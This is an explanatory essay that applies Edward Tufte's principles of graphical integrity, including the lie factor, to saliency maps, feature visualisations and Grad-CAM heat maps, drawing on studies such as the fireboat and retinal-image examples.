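# Tufte's principles of graphical integrity applied to saliency maps and feature visualisations

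## Tufte's rules and the two kinds of picture

Graphical integrity is the requirement that a chart represent its data without distortion. Its best-known rules come from Edward Tufte, who published them in 1983 with newspaper charts, company reports and scientific journals in mind. Researchers in the much younger field of interpretability try to find out what happens inside neural networks, the trained programs behind modern image recognition, and they publish many pictures. Some are saliency maps, which mark the parts of a photograph that mattered to a network's prediction. Others are feature visualisations, which are images synthesised to strongly activate one chosen part of a network.

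Tufte criticised charts of fuel standards, oil prices and traffic deaths. Somebody had counted or fixed those quantities before the charts were drawn, so a critic could check each chart against the figures. A picture of a neural network is harder to judge by his standard of honesty, because the figures behind it also need to be justified.

### The six principles

Tufte (2001), in *The Visual Display of Quantitative Information*, the second edition of the 1983 book, gives six principles of graphical integrity. In paraphrase:

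1. The size of a number on the page, as a ruler would measure it, should be directly proportional to the number.
2. Labels should be clear, detailed and thorough, with explanations written on the graphic itself.
3. Variation in the drawing should come from the data and not from changes in the design.
4. Charts of money over time should nearly always use inflation-adjusted units.
5. The drawing should vary in no more dimensions than the data have.
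6. Data should not appear out of context.

Tufte argues for these rules mostly by showing published charts that break them. In December 1978 the *New York Times* plotted OPEC oil prices on a graphic with five different vertical scales and two horizontal ones. A price of $10 for one year covers 0.31 square inches at the left and 4.69 at the right, about fifteen times the area. A reader cannot tell how much of the apparent growth comes from rising prices and how much from the changing scales.

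The rule about money reflects a more general principle that a unit should have the same value everywhere on the page. A chart of New York State's budget from 1966 to 1976 made spending appear to climb steeply and continuously. Over roughly those years, the state's population grew by 10 percent, and goods and services that had cost state and local governments a dollar in 1967 cost $2.03 by 1977. When Tufte adjusted for both, spending rose by about 20 percent up to 1970 and then stayed nearly flat until 1976.

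The standard example of breaking the rule about dimensions is the shrinking dollar. In 1978 the *Washington Post* illustrated inflation with a row of banknotes, the last worth 44 cents in 1958 money. The artist shrank each note in both height and width, so its area fell much faster than its value.

Tufte tests for missing context by asking "Compared to what?" One chart showed Connecticut's traffic deaths only for 1955 and 1956, before and after the police cracked down on speeding. Deaths fell, but two data points can't rule out that deaths rise and fall every year regardless of the police. Adding the rest of the decade and the neighbouring states shows that deaths also fell elsewhere in the year of the crackdown.

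### The lie factor and the fuel-economy chart

For breaches of the rule of proportion there is a number, the lie factor:

Lie factor = size of effect shown in the graphic ÷ size of effect in the data

A Lie Factor of 1 means that the graphic shows an effect at the same size as it has in the data. Tufte counts anything above 1.05 or below 0.95 as substantial distortion. He reports that nearly all distortions in practice exaggerate the effect, and that factors between two and five are not uncommon.

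The worked example is a *New York Times* graphic from August 1978 about fuel-economy standards for new cars. Congress and the Department of Transportation had required 18 miles per gallon in 1978, rising in steps to 27.5 by 1985, an increase of (27.5 − 18) ÷ 18, or 53 percent. The artist drew the standards as lines across a road in perspective. The line for 1978 is 0.6 inches long and the line for 1985 is 5.3 inches, an increase of (5.3 − 0.6) ÷ 0.6, or 783 percent. Dividing 783 by 53 gives a lie factor of 14.8.

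The perspective made the drawing misleading. The lines change length partly because the standard changes and partly because the road narrows with distance, and viewers cannot separate the two effects. The drawing also hid the pattern in the figures. The lecture notes *Tufte on Graphics* plot them year by year as 18, 19, 20, 22, 24, 26, 27 and 27.5, so the standard rose slowly, then twice as fast from 1980 to 1983, then levelled off. Tufte's redrawing shows that curve and adds a comparison the newspaper had left out, which is that the average car on the road did 13.7 miles per gallon in 1978.

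The factor is less objective than it looks, because it depends on how someone defines "the effect". If the same chart is read backwards, from 1985 to 1978, the standard falls by 35 percent and the line shrinks by 89 percent, which gives a lie factor of 2.6 for the same drawing. In *How to Display Data Badly*, Wainer (1984) divided each change in a chart of the shrinking dollar by the smaller of the two values and got a distortion of 7.62, without remarking on the choice of base. With the 1958 dollar as the base, a fall of 56 percent is drawn as a fall of 91 percent, and the factor is only 1.6.

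Measuring the effect on the page also takes judgment. Tufte judged that the 1978 banknote should have been about twice as big, while Wainer's measurements imply nearly five times as big. A *Time* magazine drawing of oil barrels has a lie factor of 9.4 if one measures the barrels' surface and 59.4 if one measures their volume. When a drawing is truly proportional, every way of computing the effect gives a lie factor of 1, so the lie factor is better for detecting distortion than for measuring how much there is.

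Others have since adapted the rule of proportion. Calling Bullshit's *The Principle of Proportional Ink* narrows it to shaded regions, whose area should be proportional to the value they represent. Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues apply it to saliency maps, where every pixel has the same area, so brightness or colour must represent the value.

### Ink, junk and small multiples

Tufte's theory covers economy as well as integrity. The data-ink ratio is the share of a graphic's ink that can't be erased without losing data. A recording of brain waves has a ratio close to 1 because every wiggle is a measurement. Tufte found a ratio of zero in the third reprinting of a scatterplot of voter registration in 104 cities, which kept the grid lines but omitted the points. Ink that carries data can also be redundant. A shaded and labelled bar in a bar chart shows its height in six ways, five of which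 could be removed.

Tufte advises maximising the data-ink ratio only "within reason". He considers the principle sensible for perhaps two-thirds of statistical graphics, and the ratio ill-defined or inappropriate for the rest. This limit matters for pictures of networks, which are often laid over a photograph, because it is not obvious whether the photograph in a saliency map counts as data, a label or decoration.

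Chartjunk is Tufte's word for decoration that carries no data. In scientific work, the main kinds are hatching that seems to shimmer, heavy grids, and graphics whose whole structure is designed around style. Tufte calls this last kind "ducks", after a duck-shaped shop on Long Island. Computers made chartjunk easy to produce. In the manual for one widely distributed graphics package, 68 percent of the sample charts had shimmering patterns.

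Small multiples are the most useful of Tufte's designs for what follows. They are a series of small graphics that share the same variables and design and differ only in one further variable. Tufte compares them to the frames of a film. One example maps air pollution over Los Angeles in twenty-three frames, one for each hour. Because the design stays fixed, any change a viewer notices is a change in the data, and the viewer can answer the question "compared to what?" from the same page.

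### The later principles: evidence and cause

Tufte's 2006 book *Beautiful Evidence* shifts the emphasis from distortion to reasoning. Its chapter *The Fundamental Principles of Analytical Design* derives rules for displays from what people do when they think about evidence. A display should show comparisons, causality and mechanism, include more than two variables, integrate words with numbers and images, document its sources and scales, and above all have content worth displaying.

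The running example is a map of Napoleon's invasion of Russia that the retired French engineer Charles Joseph Minard published in 1869. A band across the map represents the army, and its width shows how many soldiers were still alive. The army had 422,000 soldiers when it crossed the Nieman River in June 1812 and 10,000 when it crossed back. Tufte thinks the map is one of the best statistical graphics ever made, but by his own measurement the band is out of proportion. One soldier in 42 survived, while the band at the river is 1/28 as wide on the return as on the way in.

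Tufte puts the principle of comparison first, and it extends to plain images. A review of the book, Eye's *Tufte tackles reckless information design* (2012), says that where a newspaper would print a photograph of Saturn, Tufte would add the Earth to show scale.

The principle about causality is more demanding than the 1983 rules. A good display should help people find out what causes what, since that is usually why they examine evidence. Minard's map includes a line of falling temperatures beneath the line of the retreat, and the two run loosely parallel. Tufte writes that the parallelism "has no evidential value". The case that the cold killed the army rests instead on the eyewitness accounts that Minard cites as sources.

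Images in computing are often poorly documented. Tufte counted the images in thirteen computer-science books on technical visualisation and found complete scales and labels on only 20 percent of them. Sixty percent had no scales or labelled dimensions.

### What an image classifier computes

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "labrador retriever" or "teapot". It receives a colour photograph as three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a photograph 224 pixels high and 224 wide becomes 150,528 numbers.

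A neural network turns these into probabilities through a stack of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before. *Inceptionism*, by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, puts the typical number of layers at 10 to 30. Each layer consists of neurons. A neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is a single number, the neuron's activation. In image networks, a channel is a group of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in the picture. The word "unit" covers both neurons and channels. Researchers typically average a channel's activations to get one number.

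Engineers train the network by showing it millions of labelled examples and adjusting the weights a little at a time until it classifies them correctly. This produces a working classifier but no explanation of how it works. Researchers have found some order inside, though. Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes a progression in GoogLeNet, a well-studied classifier, in which early layers respond to edges, later ones to textures and patterns, and still later ones to parts of objects.

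Both kinds of picture depend on gradients. A gradient gives, for each input number, the rate at which the output would change if that input rose very slightly and the others stayed the same. Suppose a toy network takes in three pixels, *a*, *b* and *c*, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and computes the score 2*a* + *bc*. For an image with *a* = 0.5, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.9, the score is 1.09. Brightening *a* raises the score at a rate of 2. Because *b* and *c* are multiplied together, brightening *b* raises the score at a rate equal to *c*, which is 0.9, and brightening *c* raises it at a rate equal to *b*, which is 0.1. The gradient is therefore (2, 0.9, 0.1). Real networks have far more terms, but the calculus is the same, and software computes gradients quickly by working backwards from the output to the input.

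### How researchers make the two pictures

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) described attribution and feature visualisation as the two major threads then forming in the study of neural networks. Attribution starts from a particular input, while feature visualisation starts from a part of the network.

To make the simplest kind of saliency map, a researcher picks one photograph and one output, say the score for "labrador retriever", and computes the gradient of that score with respect to every pixel. This gives each pixel an attribution, a number for its part in the output. (Other methods compute attributions differently, for instance by comparing the photograph with a baseline such as an all-black image, but they also produce a number for each pixel or region.) To draw the map, the researcher reduces the three gradient values of each colour pixel to one, often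 by keeping the largest in absolute size, then rescales the results so that the largest attribution is white and zero is black. The researcher may also apply a colour scheme, lay the map over the photograph, or both. The three pixels of the toy image would appear at 100, 45 and 5 percent of full brightness.

A feature visualisation needs no photograph. The researcher picks a unit, leaves the weights of the network alone, and searches for the image that makes the unit's activation as large as possible. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019) writes the problem as

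x* = arg maxₓ a(θ, x)

where θ stands for the parameters of the network, a for the activation of the chosen neuron, and x* for the image that wins. The search usually begins with random noise. A program computes the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels, nudges every pixel a little way uphill, and repeats this many times. (Training uses the same calculus the other way round: it keeps the images and changes the weights.) The raw result tends to look like noise, so researchers add regularisers, constraints that push the image towards something more natural. Molnar's *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter, lists several, among them jittering or rotating the image before each step and penalising differences between neighbouring pixels.

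Suppose the toy formula describes a unit. The image that activates it most is three white pixels, with an activation of 3. This image correctly shows what maximises the activation, but it doesn't show that *b* and *c* count only in combination. Olah and colleagues call images made this way "idealized examples", which is a fair description because they are generated rather than photographed.

### From the network to the viewer

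A method extracts numbers from a network's computation, a researcher turns the numbers into a drawing, and a viewer draws a conclusion from it. Something can go wrong in three separate gaps: between the network and the numbers, between the numbers and the drawing, and between the drawing and the viewer's conclusion. Tufte doesn't discuss neural networks in these books, but all three gaps have counterparts there.

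Tufte includes a set of maps showing cancer death rates in 3,056 American counties. The rates come from death certificates, and doctors in different places and periods recorded causes of death differently, so some of the clusters on the maps may reflect doctors' habits rather than cancer deaths. Tufte calls this "a defect of data rather than graphical composition", and redrawing the maps would not fix it. A mismatch between what a network computes and the attributions shown in a saliency map is the same kind of defect. Interpretability researchers call the degree to which an explanation matches the network's computation its faithfulness, and even a well-drawn saliency map can lack it entirely.

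The same cancer maps also mislead because they shade whole counties, which makes a large, sparsely populated county stand out more than a small, crowded one, even when the figures for both are sound. In a saliency map, the rescaling, the colours, any smoothing and the photograph underneath can create a similar mismatch between the numbers and the drawing.

Minard's temperature line is an example of the last gap. Even if the temperatures are right and plotted correctly, a reader can wrongly conclude that the drawing proves causation. Pictures of networks invite the same mistake, partly because of how people present them. When Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) introduced a display that combined both kinds of picture, it told readers they could see that the network had detected a floppy ear and how this raised the probability of a labrador. This claim about mechanism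 may well be true, but seeing what looks like an ear in the picture is not enough to establish it.

The lie factor can measure only the gap between the numbers and the drawing. It divides the size of an effect in the drawing by its size in the data, so people must agree on the data before they can compute it. This was easy for the fuel standards, because the government had set the figures of 18 and 27.5. It is harder for the toy network. Its saliency map draws pixel *b* nine times as bright as pixel *c*, and the slope at *b* is nine times the slope at *c*, so the lie factor is exactly 1. But a critic might hold that a pixel's part in the score is the amount the score falls when the pixel is blacked out. Blacking out either pixel lowers the score by 0.09. On those data the pixels do not differ, yet the drawing shows *b* as 800 percent brighter, and the lie factor is undefined because its denominator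 is zero. The lie factor cannot settle which set of numbers describes the network.

Tufte's rules are hard even to start applying to a feature visualisation, because its pixels are the output of a search and do not plot a separate table of figures. The one obvious number, the activation that the image reached, does not appear in the picture unless somebody prints it underneath.

Tufte also deliberately left the viewer's perception out of the lie factor. Psychologists had found that the area people report for a circle grows roughly as the true area raised to the power 0.8, give or take 0.3. If one circle is 3.14 times as large as another, a person with an exponent of 0.8 would call it about 2.5 times as large, while people at the two ends of the range would say 1.8 and 3.5. Tufte found this discouraging, noted that perception also changes with context and experience, and settled for measuring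 physical size on the page. A drawing with a lie factor of 1 can therefore still mislead, and it takes an experiment with people to find out whom it misleads.

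## The fireboat map and the rule of proportion

*Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions* (Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) cites Tufte and applies his rule of proportion to saliency maps. The paper takes the network and its attributions as given and examines only whether the picture represents the attributions truthfully, which is all the lie factor can measure.

Their main example is a photograph of a fireboat with jets of water to the left and right. A GoogLeNet classifier's top label for it is "fireboat". The researchers used integrated gradients to give each pixel an attribution for that label. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced this method, which here compares the photograph with an all-black baseline.

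### A proportional map that hides most of its data

In a saliency map, the rule of proportion means a feature with twice the attribution of another should look twice as bright. An ordinary digital image stores the brightness of each colour at each pixel as a code from 0 to 255. The obvious way to follow the rule is the usual linear rescaling, which gives the largest attribution the code 255. Sundararajan and colleagues use green for positive attributions, which count towards the label, and red for negative ones. Their first fireboat map shows only the positive attributions.

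The map highlights the water jets on the left and leaves the boat and the jets on the right dark. That darkness is mostly an effect of the drawing, though a viewer might well conclude that the network recognised a fireboat by the jets on the left. The attributions are long-tailed, meaning that a few pixels have very large values while a great many have small values that add up to most of the total. When the researchers drew only the 500 pixels with the largest attributions, which account for 7.7 percent of the total, the picture looked much like the full map.

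The pattern in the fireboat map also appeared when the researchers counted, over 63 images, how many pixels it takes to reach a given share of the attribution. In an image 1,024 pixels square, a map has to show around 150,000 of the roughly one million pixels to cover 80 percent of the attribution, while the proportional map shows around 500. Gradient × image and guided backpropagation gave similar results, so the long tail is not specific to integrated gradients.

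Tufte's own examples seldom have this problem, because they mostly show numbers as lengths and areas. A reader can still see a bar one twenty-fifth as tall as its neighbour, but a pixel one twenty-fifth as bright as its neighbour looks black. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore add a requirement of their own, coverage: a large fraction of the important features should be visible. They list it with three requirements they consider standard, which are graphical integrity, morphological clarity (features should have a clear form) and layer separation (both the attributions and the photograph should be visible).

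### What clipping costs

The simplest way to improve coverage is clipping. The programmer picks a threshold, lowers every attribution above it to the threshold, then scales the values as before. For the fireboat, Sundararajan and colleagues put the threshold at the 99th percentile, so clipping changes only the top 1 percent of pixels.

To show the benefit of clipping, they rank the pixels from the largest attribution down and find the one at which the running total reaches 75 percent. The largest attribution is about 25 times this pixel's, so without clipping the pixel gets a code near 10, which looks black. Clipping cuts the ratio to 5, which raises the pixel's code to about 50 and lets a viewer see three-quarters of the attribution.

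The lie factor puts a number on the cost. In the data, the step from the faint pixel to the brightest is an increase of 25 − 1, or 24 times the faint value. In the drawing it is 5 − 1, or 4 times. The lie factor is

(5 − 1) ÷ (25 − 1) ≈ 0.17

Unlike most of Tufte's examples, which exaggerate the effect, this drawing shrinks it to a sixth of its true size. As with the fuel-economy chart, the Lie Factor depends on the direction of reading. The attribution falls by 96 percent from the brightest pixel to the faint one, and the code falls by 80 percent, which gives a Lie Factor of 0.83. Tufte would count both values as substantial distortion.

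Neither number describes the whole map, though. Two pixels below the threshold keep their true ratio, so the lie factor between them is 1, but all pixels above it get the same code. The largest attribution is five times the threshold, yet it looks identical to a pixel exactly at the threshold, so the lie factor for that pair is 0. Clipping suits a viewer who wants to know where the attribution lies, but it is a bad choice for finding which feature had the most, because it erases differences at the top of the range.

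The number of pixels that clipping flattens depends on whether the percentile is a share of total attribution or a share of pixels. *Model interpretability with Integrated Gradients* (A_K_Nain, 2020) provides code for Keras, a neural network library, that uses the share of attribution. Clipping at the 99th percentile then flattens the largest values that together make up 1 percent of the total. The top 500 pixels in the fireboat map hold 7.7 percent, so this would flatten at most 65 pixels. If the percentile is a share of pixels instead, and the image is 224 pixels square, clipping flattens the top 500 or so. Roughly that many are visible in the unclipped map, so clipping would remove the differences among the pixels that viewers could see before.

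### Which brightness should be proportional?

The calculation above treats a pixel's code as its brightness, but the light from a screen is not proportional to the code. W3C's *MathML version of the relative luminance definition* gives the formula for sRGB, the encoding that almost all systems for viewing web pages assume. Let *c* be the code divided by 255. The relative amount of light is then

*c* ÷ 12.92 if *c* is at most 0.04045, and ((*c* + 0.055) ÷ 1.055)^2.4 otherwise.

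Code 255 gives a relative light output of 1 and code 10 gives 0.0030, so the bright pixel emits about 329 times as much light as the faint one, although its code is only about 25 times as large.

Human vision partly offsets this, because perceived lightness rises more slowly than light does. The standard lightness scale runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, following a cube root over most of the range and a straight line close to black. On this scale, a grey pixel with code 10 has a lightness of 2.7, so white is about 36 times as light. The fireboat map is green, and pure green at full strength emits 71.52 percent as much light as white. Pure green has a lightness of 87.7 at code 255 and 2.0 at code 10, a ratio of about 45.

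For two pixels whose attributions differ 25-fold, drawn on a black background, the ratios and lie factors are as follows.

| Measure of brightness | Ratio, unclipped (255 and 10) | Lie factor | Ratio, clipped (255 and 50) | Lie factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 25.5 | 1.02 | 5.1 | 0.17 |
| Light emitted | 329 | 13.7 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Lightness, grey map | 36 | 1.5 | 4.8 | 0.16 |
| Lightness, green map | 45 | 1.8 | 5.2 | 0.17 |

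The unclipped map is proportional to the data, apart from rounding, when the two pixels are measured by their code values. When they are measured by emitted light, it exaggerates the difference almost as badly as the fuel-economy chart, which has a lie factor of 14.8, and clipping brings the pair close to proportion. When they are measured by lightness, the unclipped map overstates the difference and the clipped map understates it.

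A programmer could also make the emitted light proportional to the attribution. The faint pixel would then get code 56, which is brighter than clipping makes it, and no pixel would lose its true value. So part of the conflict between proportion and coverage comes from treating the code as the brightness. Some conflict remains because the brightest pixel would look only four or five times as light as the faint one, and the researchers want features to *appear* in proportion.

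Sundararajan and colleagues concede that exact proportion is hard to achieve, since perceived brightness is non-linear and may also depend on a pixel's surroundings. Tufte could measure a circle with a ruler, but brightness has no equally obvious physical measure. The rule of proportion can apply to saliency maps only once someone specifies which kind of brightness it covers.

The largest attribution in each map gets code 255, however small it is, so equal brightness in two maps need not mean equal attribution. An earlier fireboat example, in The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network’s prediction to its input features* (2017), is a row of gradient maps for the same photograph at different levels of exposure, each scaled separately. The post explains that the last few would look nearly black on a common scale. The row resembles Tufte's small multiples, but its scale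 changes from frame to frame, much as the vertical scale did in the *New York Times* chart of oil prices.

### Clear shapes over a visible photograph

Clipping makes faint pixels easier to see, and many of them are scattered specks. Sundararajan and colleagues clean up the map with two standard morphological operations from image processing. Closing fills small holes in a highlighted region, and opening removes small stray spots. Their resulting maps of a baboon and an African hunting dog are less cluttered and easier to read.

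A designer who filled a gap between two bars in a bar chart would be inventing data. Closing does something similar, since it brightens pixels whose own attributions are low. The researchers justify it by the needs of a person who has to make a decision, but they acknowledge that a network might rely on a texture that looks like noise, and a tidier map would then represent the network less faithfully. They advise treating the clean-up as a separate setting.

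Layer separation, which comes from another of Tufte's books, *Envisioning Information* (1990), helps to settle whether the photograph under a saliency map counts as decoration. The photograph shows what the highlighted pixels depict, so removing it to improve the data-ink ratio would make the map much less useful. But combining the two layers can distort both. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog multiplied the photograph by the attributions, which dims unimportant pixels but leaves an important black pixel black. A_K_Nain's code adds green to the photograph, and an important white pixel stays white because its green is already at the maximum. In both cases some of the variation in the combined image comes from the photograph, contrary to Tufte's rule that it should come from the data.

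Sundararajan and colleagues lay their attributions over a grey copy of the photograph instead. The colours no longer collide, but the viewer loses a clear view of the original. On a screen, a click could switch between the two. For a still picture they suggest outlines, which a program draws in four steps:

1. It sets every non-zero attribution to 1, which leaves a mask of ones and zeros.
2. It groups touching pixels into regions.
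3. It ranks the regions by the attribution inside each one and keeps the top few.
4. It erases the interiors, so that only the borders remain.

An outline leaves the photograph visible but doesn't show attribution in proportion within the map. A region with ten times the attribution of another gets the same kind of line. A_K_Nain's code also differs from the published recipe in how it chooses regions. It keeps at most three, and because it has already replaced the attributions with ones and zeros, it ranks them by area. A large region with little attribution can therefore displace a small region with a lot.

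Tufte's rule about labels applies easily to saliency maps. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend printing the class name and prediction score on the map and, if it distinguishes positive from negative attributions, labelling which is which. One of their examples, a map for a bird called an indigo bunting, also lists the drawing settings. Software defaults don't always follow this advice. By default, the drawing function in Captum, an interpretability library from Meta, clips the largest values, up to 2 percent of the total attribution, and discards the sign, which can make maps from very different networks look alike. It prints a title or colour bar only if the user asks for one. The colour bar shows rescaled values with a maximum of 1, so a viewer cannot recover the original attributions or tell where the clipping began.

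### Five ophthalmologists compare the drawings

To find out whether experts value the extra coverage, Sundararajan and colleagues studied diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. The network correctly graded one photograph of a severe case, with small bulges in the blood vessels and bleeding throughout the retina. The unclipped map left out many of these signs, particularly at the lower right, and only weakly marked some abnormal vessels that matter for the diagnosis. The clipped map made these features easier to see, and both of the ophthalmologists who judged this image preferred it.

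Over the whole study, the doctors had the opposite preference. Five board-certified ophthalmologists took part, and two of them judged each image independently. Each doctor first graded the photograph alone, then saw two maps of the same attributions side by side, in random left-right order, and chose the one that better supported the evaluation. The doctor could also tick reasons, such as a map missing important features or highlighting irrelevant ones.

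On 87 images, the doctors preferred the unclipped map to the clipped one by about two to one. The unclipped map more often missed important features, which tended to be why they preferred the clipped map in the other third of cases. The clipped map more often highlighted features the doctors considered irrelevant, and they did not find further coverage helpful once a map showed the important features.

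The doctors also compared the clipped map with outlines on 51 images. The outlines missed more features, probably because the clean-up had removed small ones, but the doctors still preferred the outlines, again by about two to one. In 31 of the 36 judgements against the outlines, the doctor gave missing features as a reason.

The first result doesn't show that doctors want strict proportion. The clipped retinal maps flattened all values above the 95th percentile, a lower threshold than the fireboat map's 99th, and set those below the 30th to zero. The researchers think these settings were too aggressive. Outlines don't preserve proportion but still beat the clipped map, so clutter may have bothered the doctors more than distorted ratios. Nobody compared the outlines directly with the unclipped maps, for lack of time.

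The study measured preference. Sundararajan and colleagues say that they would ideally have measured how accurately doctors diagnose with each map, but that this was beyond the scope of the paper. The "errors" were features that a doctor thought were missing or irrelevant, whatever role they played in the network. The error bars are probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if every judgement were independent, though only five doctors took part.

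A larger experiment gives better evidence that the drawing alone can change a viewer's verdict. For *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) recruited 90 people, mostly without a known background in AI, and asked them whether saliency maps matched an object in a photograph. In each of 60 trials, a participant saw one set of attributions drawn with nine settings and selected every drawing that captured the object well. One group saw heat maps, another saw contour lines, and a third saw masks that hid everything below a threshold. The researchers chose attributions that fitted the object imperfectly.

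People typically accepted some of the nine drawings and rejected the rest, although all nine were drawn from the same numbers. They accepted 3.6 drawings on average when the highlighted area was too large for the object, and 2.4 when it was too small. For heat maps, the lower limit, below which everything gets the darkest colour, affected these judgements most. Clipping at the top, which distorts proportion in the fireboat map, had less influence.

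These participants tolerated excess more readily than omission, while the ophthalmologists often objected to excess. However, the tasks differed. Zhao and colleagues asked about the outline of an object everyone could see, whereas the doctors were looking for small signs of disease and had reason to resent distractions. A setting that suits one audience may not suit another, which supports the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to give viewers a slider for coverage.

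### Tidy maps and confirmation bias

It is risky for designers to rely on users' preferences, because people may prefer a map that agrees with them. Sundararajan and colleagues say that people start to ignore an explanation if it is too cluttered. They add that tuning an explanation to highlight what people already consider important feeds confirmation bias and hides the cases where the network reached its answer differently. The researchers chose a task in which doctors could easily find all the relevant signs of disease themselves, which should reduce this bias but can't rule it out.

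The warning applies to their own methods. Opening deletes small spots, and an outline keeps only a few regions. Both make a map look more like one an expert would draw by hand, whether or not the network works that way. These changes need not affect the lie factor, since the remaining pixels can still be in proportion to one another.

After clipping, one of the retinal maps highlights a notch in the photograph that is not a sign of disease. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the network learned to use the notch as a clue because certain makes of camera photographed a disproportionate share of some kinds of case. A doctor comparing maps could reasonably tick "highlighted irrelevant features". A designer who then tuned the map to suit the doctor would remove evidence of a fault in the network.

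## The Grad-CAM heat map, a coarse grid drawn as a smooth picture

Integrated gradients gave every pixel of the fireboat photograph its own attribution, but Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) often produces only 49 numbers for a whole photograph. A program then stretches them over the image and colours them, usually from blue for low values to red for high ones. The resulting soft-edged heat maps are common in papers on medical image classifiers. They look far more detailed than the numbers behind them, which is the kind of fault that Tufte's rules do cover.

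### From feature maps to a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, take their numbers from the network's last convolutional layer, which is the last layer made up of channels. The activations of each channel form a small grid, or feature map, that roughly preserves the layout of the photograph. Neurons this late in the network tend to respond to things like parts of objects, while the layers that follow lose track of position. The method has six steps:

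1. Choose a class and compute the gradient of its score with respect to every activation in the layer.
2. Average the gradients over each channel's grid, which gives the channel a single weight.
3. Multiply each feature map by its weight and add up the results, cell by cell.
4. Replace negative values with zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the photograph.
6. Rescale the values, colour them and lay them over the photograph.

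In symbols, the weight of channel *k* is

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

where y is the score for the class, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the activation of channel *k* in row *i* and column *j*, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. The map before enlargement is

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ)

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because they want only the features that count towards the class, and negative cells probably belong to other objects in the picture. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen object.

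A small example shows what this step discards. Suppose a network's last layer has two channels on a 2 by 2 grid. The network averages each channel, multiplies the averages by 2 and −4, and adds the results to get the score for "dog". For one photograph, the first channel has activations of 4 and 0 in the top row and 1 and 0 in the bottom row. The second has 0 and 3 in the top row and 0 and 2 in the bottom row. Both channels average 1.25, so the score is 2.5 − 5 = −2.5. The gradient is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 everywhere in the first channel and −4 ÷ 4 = −1 everywhere in the second. Multiplying each channel by its gradient and adding the two gives 2 and −3 in the top row and 0.5 and −2 in the bottom row.

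These four values add up to exactly the score, −2.5. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) point out in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* that this holds, apart from a constant, for any network that ends by averaging its channels and taking a weighted sum. In such a network, each cell's value is its contribution to the score. In networks with more layers after the last convolutional one, the weights only approximate what those layers do.

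Step 4 turns the −3 and the −2 into zeros. After rescaling, the top left cell has the maximum value of 1, so the picture shows a bright red corner for a class that the network scored below zero. The two cells with evidence against "dog" get the same blue as a cell with no evidence.

A cell in the last convolutional layer also draws on a much larger area of the photograph than the square it occupies in the heat map, because each layer combines neighbouring values from the layer below.

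### 49 numbers, 50,176 pixels

Many classifiers take in a photograph 224 pixels square and end with a 7 by 7 grid. A heat map the size of the photograph has 50,176 pixels but is drawn from only 49 numbers, so each number covers a 32 by 32 square, or 1,024 pixels. The older networks in the Grad-CAM paper have a 14 by 14 grid, so each number covers 256 pixels. The main network of Chapagai and colleagues takes in X-rays 320 pixels square and ends with a 10 by 10 grid, so each number again covers 1,024 pixels.

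Selvaraju and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the four nearest grid values. This makes the grid's coarseness less obvious than it would be if each square were a single colour. Suppose two neighbouring cells have values of 1.0 and 0.2. Their centres are 32 pixels apart, so the picture fades from one to the other by 0.025 per pixel. The network computed the two end values, but the slope between them depends on the choice of interpolation formula.

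This slope clearly breaks Tufte's rule that variation in the drawing should come from the data. His rule about dimensions fits less well, because the grid and the picture both have two dimensions and one value at each point. The drawing adds resolution, which the six principles don't mention separately. The lie factor doesn't help much either, because it is 1 at the centres of the cells and there are no data between them to divide by.

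Viewers may mistake the edge of a red region for a precise boundary. The edge may appear to follow the outline of a dog's head, but the grid can place it only to within about a seventh of the picture's width. *DD-CAM* (2026), which introduces a more selective variant of the method, lists enlarging the grid to the size of the picture among its limitations because this can make the highlighted regions imprecise.

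### Every map has a red spot

Programs usually scale each Grad-CAM map to its own maximum, as with the fireboat maps, so a peak of 10 in one photograph and a peak of 1 in another both appear red. The first peak is 900 percent higher than the second, but both are drawn in the same colour, so the lie factor between the two maps is 0.

One of the experiments by Selvaraju and colleagues shows how far a map can drift from the network's answer. They took a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat and changed its pixels imperceptibly until the network was more than 99.99 percent sure that it showed an airliner. The probability of "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM still located the dog when asked for "boxer", and the cat when asked for "tiger cat". The researchers present this as robustness, which is reasonable if the aim is to find dogs. But a viewer who saw only the dog map would have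 no idea that the network had all but ruled out a dog. (A class's probability also falls when the score of another class rises, so the evidence for "boxer" may not have shrunk nearly as much as the probability did.)

The height of a map's peak can be useful. In another test, Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for a network's five most probable classes and let the method reject a class if its map's largest value fell below a threshold. Grad-CAM scored 70.58 percent, against 60.30 percent for a rival method. Scaling each map to its own maximum hides the value this rule depends on.

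*Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) still normalises the heat maps, then keeps only the top 20 percent of values to suppress background noise. A map made this way has a highlighted region even when the network detected almost nothing.

### What a rainbow does to the numbers

The usual colour scale runs from blue through cyan, green and yellow to red. These colours represent a steadily rising number badly, as the lightness scale used for the fireboat map shows. A plain grey scale provides a comparison.

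| Value in the map | Rainbow colour | Lightness | Lightness on a grey scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Blue | 32 | 0 |
| 0.25 | Cyan | 91 | 27 |
| 0.5 | Green | 88 | 54 |
| 0.75 | Yellow | 97 | 77 |
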